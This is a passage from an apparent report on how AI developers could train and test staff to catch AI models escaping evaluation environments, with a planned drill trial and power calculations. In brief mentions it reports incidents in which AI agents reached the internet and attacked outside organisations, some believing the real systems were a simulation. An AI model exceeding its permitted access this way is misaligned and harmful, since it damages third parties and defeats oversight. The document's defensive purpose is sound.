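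Kroll and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to argue the point each time. A company could decide that any sign of a model reaching outside its test environment stops the run until someone outside the project approves a restart. The on-call engineer then wouldn't have to weigh the alert against a release date. But false alarms would also stop useful work, and if there were ten for every real escape, staff would soon press for a weaker rule. Such a rule also can't cover a vague worry that a test is badly designed, which someone still has to judge.

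Kroll and colleagues also doubt the value of appointing an official critic. In experiments, a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the role as a formality. A developer that names a "safety champion" in every team therefore has little evidence that the role makes a difference until it can point to decisions that the champions changed.

Much of their evidence comes from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had warned about launching in the cold. Disasters are a biased sample, because when a warning works there is no accident to study. Zohar and Polachek's trial with supervisors also showed that planned programmes can change some of what people mean by culture. A company can accept the warning about culture in general and still test whether a course changes particular acts.

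### Five behaviours to measure

An AI developer could start with five actions, each of which would have made a difference in the 2026 incidents or could plausibly make one in the next incident.

| Behaviour | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a test environment is isolated | Share of deliberately planted faults that staff find before starting | Staff may learn to look only for the kind of fault used in drills |
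| Recording departures from an evaluation plan | Share of departures found by an independent reviewer that staff had recorded | The reviewer can find only those that left a trace |
| Raising a concern | Share of planted problems that someone raises, and share of real concerns that get a reasoned decision within two weeks | Staff may report technical faults but not challenge a deadline |
| Stopping a run | Shares of dangerous and harmless runs that staff stop in a drill | Someone who stops everything catches every dangerous run |
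| Reporting an incident on time | Hours from the first alert to the report | The clock may start only when someone admits there is an incident |

A departure from the plan might be a test run with fewer safeguards or wider network access than agreed. The table uses the share of departures that staff record because a raw count would be as ambiguous as a count of near-miss reports.

The company has to balance the risk of missing dangerous runs against the risk of stopping harmless ones. Suppose one engineer stops 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 80 per cent of harmless ones, while another stops 80 per cent of dangerous runs and 20 per cent of harmless ones. The second is much better at telling dangerous runs from harmless ones, scoring 1.68 on the *d′* scale from the German phishing study, compared with 0.44 for the first. But the first misses half as many dangerous runs. If a missed escape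 could be disastrous and a restart takes an hour, the company may prefer the first engineer's mistakes while it trains both to judge better.

How quickly a company seems to report an incident depends a lot on which event the time is counted from. OpenAI went public one day after finding evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but that was 24 days after its monitoring tool had flagged them and about eight weeks after a team had first seen models reach the internet. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that is slow to recognise an incident can therefore still report it on time, so its internal measure of reporting time should start from the first alert.

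Companies should keep incident counts out of bonus formulas, because rewarding low counts would also reward people for not reporting incidents.

### What carries over from other industries

The findings about supervisors and feedback probably carry over best to AI developers, because an engineer who skips a check, like the maintenance worker who leaves off the padlock, saves time and usually sees no harm result.

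Safety training may have smaller effects at AI developers than in factories because most of the harm falls on outsiders, and training meant to protect outsiders has tended to work less well. OpenAI said that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected to its systems, though this did not always mean that anyone had seen confidential data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Staff at a developer may therefore never hear about the harm unless their employer tells them. A short account of each incident, including what the other organisation had to do to repair the damage, would give them some of this feedback.

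AI developers also have relatively few people in the most critical jobs. A company may have only a few dozen engineers who set up dangerous evaluations or respond to alerts at night. That is too few for precise statistics, but a trainer can watch each of them practise.

The work also changes faster than in most industries. Anthropic replaced much of its procedure for cybersecurity evaluations in about a month. An annual course would have kept teaching the old one for much of the following year. Data on how quickly people lose physical skills, such as resuscitation, are of limited use when a procedure may be obsolete before anyone forgets it. It would make more sense to hold a short practice session whenever a procedure changes, and regular drills for rare emergencies. Instructions for what to do when unsure, such as pausing the run and calling someone, will probably change less often than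 the software.

Pilots and nuclear reactor operators need licences and have to pass regular checks, but nobody needs a licence to start a dangerous AI evaluation, so each employer decides who is competent. A developer could create its own licence by letting only people who have passed a recent drill start high-risk tests, and its access controls could enforce this automatically. Its own examiners might pass everyone when a release is close and few people are qualified, so an outside examiner would help.

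Finally, AI agents do a growing share of the work. Anthropic says its staff's use of autonomous agents had grown by April to a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for. Staff courses do not train these agents. If an agent checks whether each test environment is isolated, the share of tests with a check could reach 100 per cent without any change in what employees do. Records should therefore show whether a person or an agent made each check.

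People will increasingly set limits for agents and respond to alerts about them. This is hard to do well because people who supervise automated systems tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening, as Kroll and colleagues point out. Someone who has dismissed 50 harmless alerts may not look closely at the next one. Occasional test alerts would show whether reviewers are still paying attention, and may help them stay attentive.

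### A trial with 400 staff

Suppose an AI developer has 400 employees who set up evaluations or respond to alerts. It chooses 200 at random for half a day's practice in checking isolation and stopping a run. All 400 have the written procedures, and the technical safeguards stay on for everyone. The company holds drills one month and six months after the training, then trains the other 200.

In each drill, the company gives every employee an ordinary-looking request to start an evaluation. The organisers have left open a connection to their own harmless server. Anyone who finds the connection before starting the evaluation passes, and software records the result. The drill uses a simple program instead of a capable model, so it can't do any damage if someone fails.

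If 70 per cent of the untrained group pass, the number needed in each group to detect a pass rate of 82 per cent among trained staff is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.12² ≈ 195.

With 200 people in each group, the trial could detect a rise from 70 to about 82 per cent. That rise is equivalent to an effect size of 0.37, close to the average Hutchinson and colleagues found for compliance in high-risk industries. If the training had as small an effect as the San Diego training had on clicks, the pass rate would rise only to about 72 per cent, and the company would need about 6,500 people in each group to detect that rise.

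To keep the training from spreading to the untrained group, the company could choose whole teams at random, but the results would be less precise. With teams of eight whose members are slightly alike (an *r* of 0.1), 200 people provide as much information as about 118 independent ones. The smallest detectable rise would then be from 70 to about 85 per cent.

The trial would be less good at measuring how quickly the effect fades. Suppose again that each group has 200 independent people, and that the trained group passes 82 per cent of the time after one month and 76 per cent after six, while the untrained group stays at 70. The gain from training has halved, from 12 percentage points to six. But the margin of error at six months would be about nine points either way, so the remaining gain could be due to chance. The fall could be too, unless each person's results were very consistent between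 the two tests.

Giving each person several drills would let the trial detect a smaller improvement. With three drills per person at each stage, and moderate correlation between each person's results (an *r* of 0.3), it could detect a rise from 70 to about 79 per cent. However, with so many drills, people might start looking for them. The first drill is also practice, so it could improve the untrained group's results at six months and make the training look less effective. The company could check this by leaving half of each group out of the first round, but the one-month result would then be much less precise.

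Frequent drills also create a risk that someone will mistake a real alert for an exercise. In Anthropic's incidents, the models attacked real systems partly because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The company should tell staff to treat every alert as real until an organiser says otherwise, and should not drill people who are on call for a dangerous test.

Many companies have too few people for such a trial. With only 20 people in each group, a company would have a good chance of detecting an improvement only if the pass rate rose from 70 to nearly 100 per cent. Several developers could use the same drill and pool the results, preferably with an outside body in charge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of a company's whole organisation, including interviews with staff and periodic assessments of its safety culture.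 Auditors could choose the dates of the drills and check the logs. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, which would be likely if managers knew the dates and prepared their teams.

The company would also need to test its managers, because the warnings at OpenAI did not change the decisions of people with the power to delay a test. Organisers could tell managers that drills may happen, then have an engineer raise a serious concern a few days before a planned release. They would record whether each manager paused the test, asked for an independent review or told the engineer to carry on. Forty managers would be too few to measure the effect of a course precisely, but if 30 of them told the engineer to carry on, the company would know that training more engineers to speak up was not its most urgent task.
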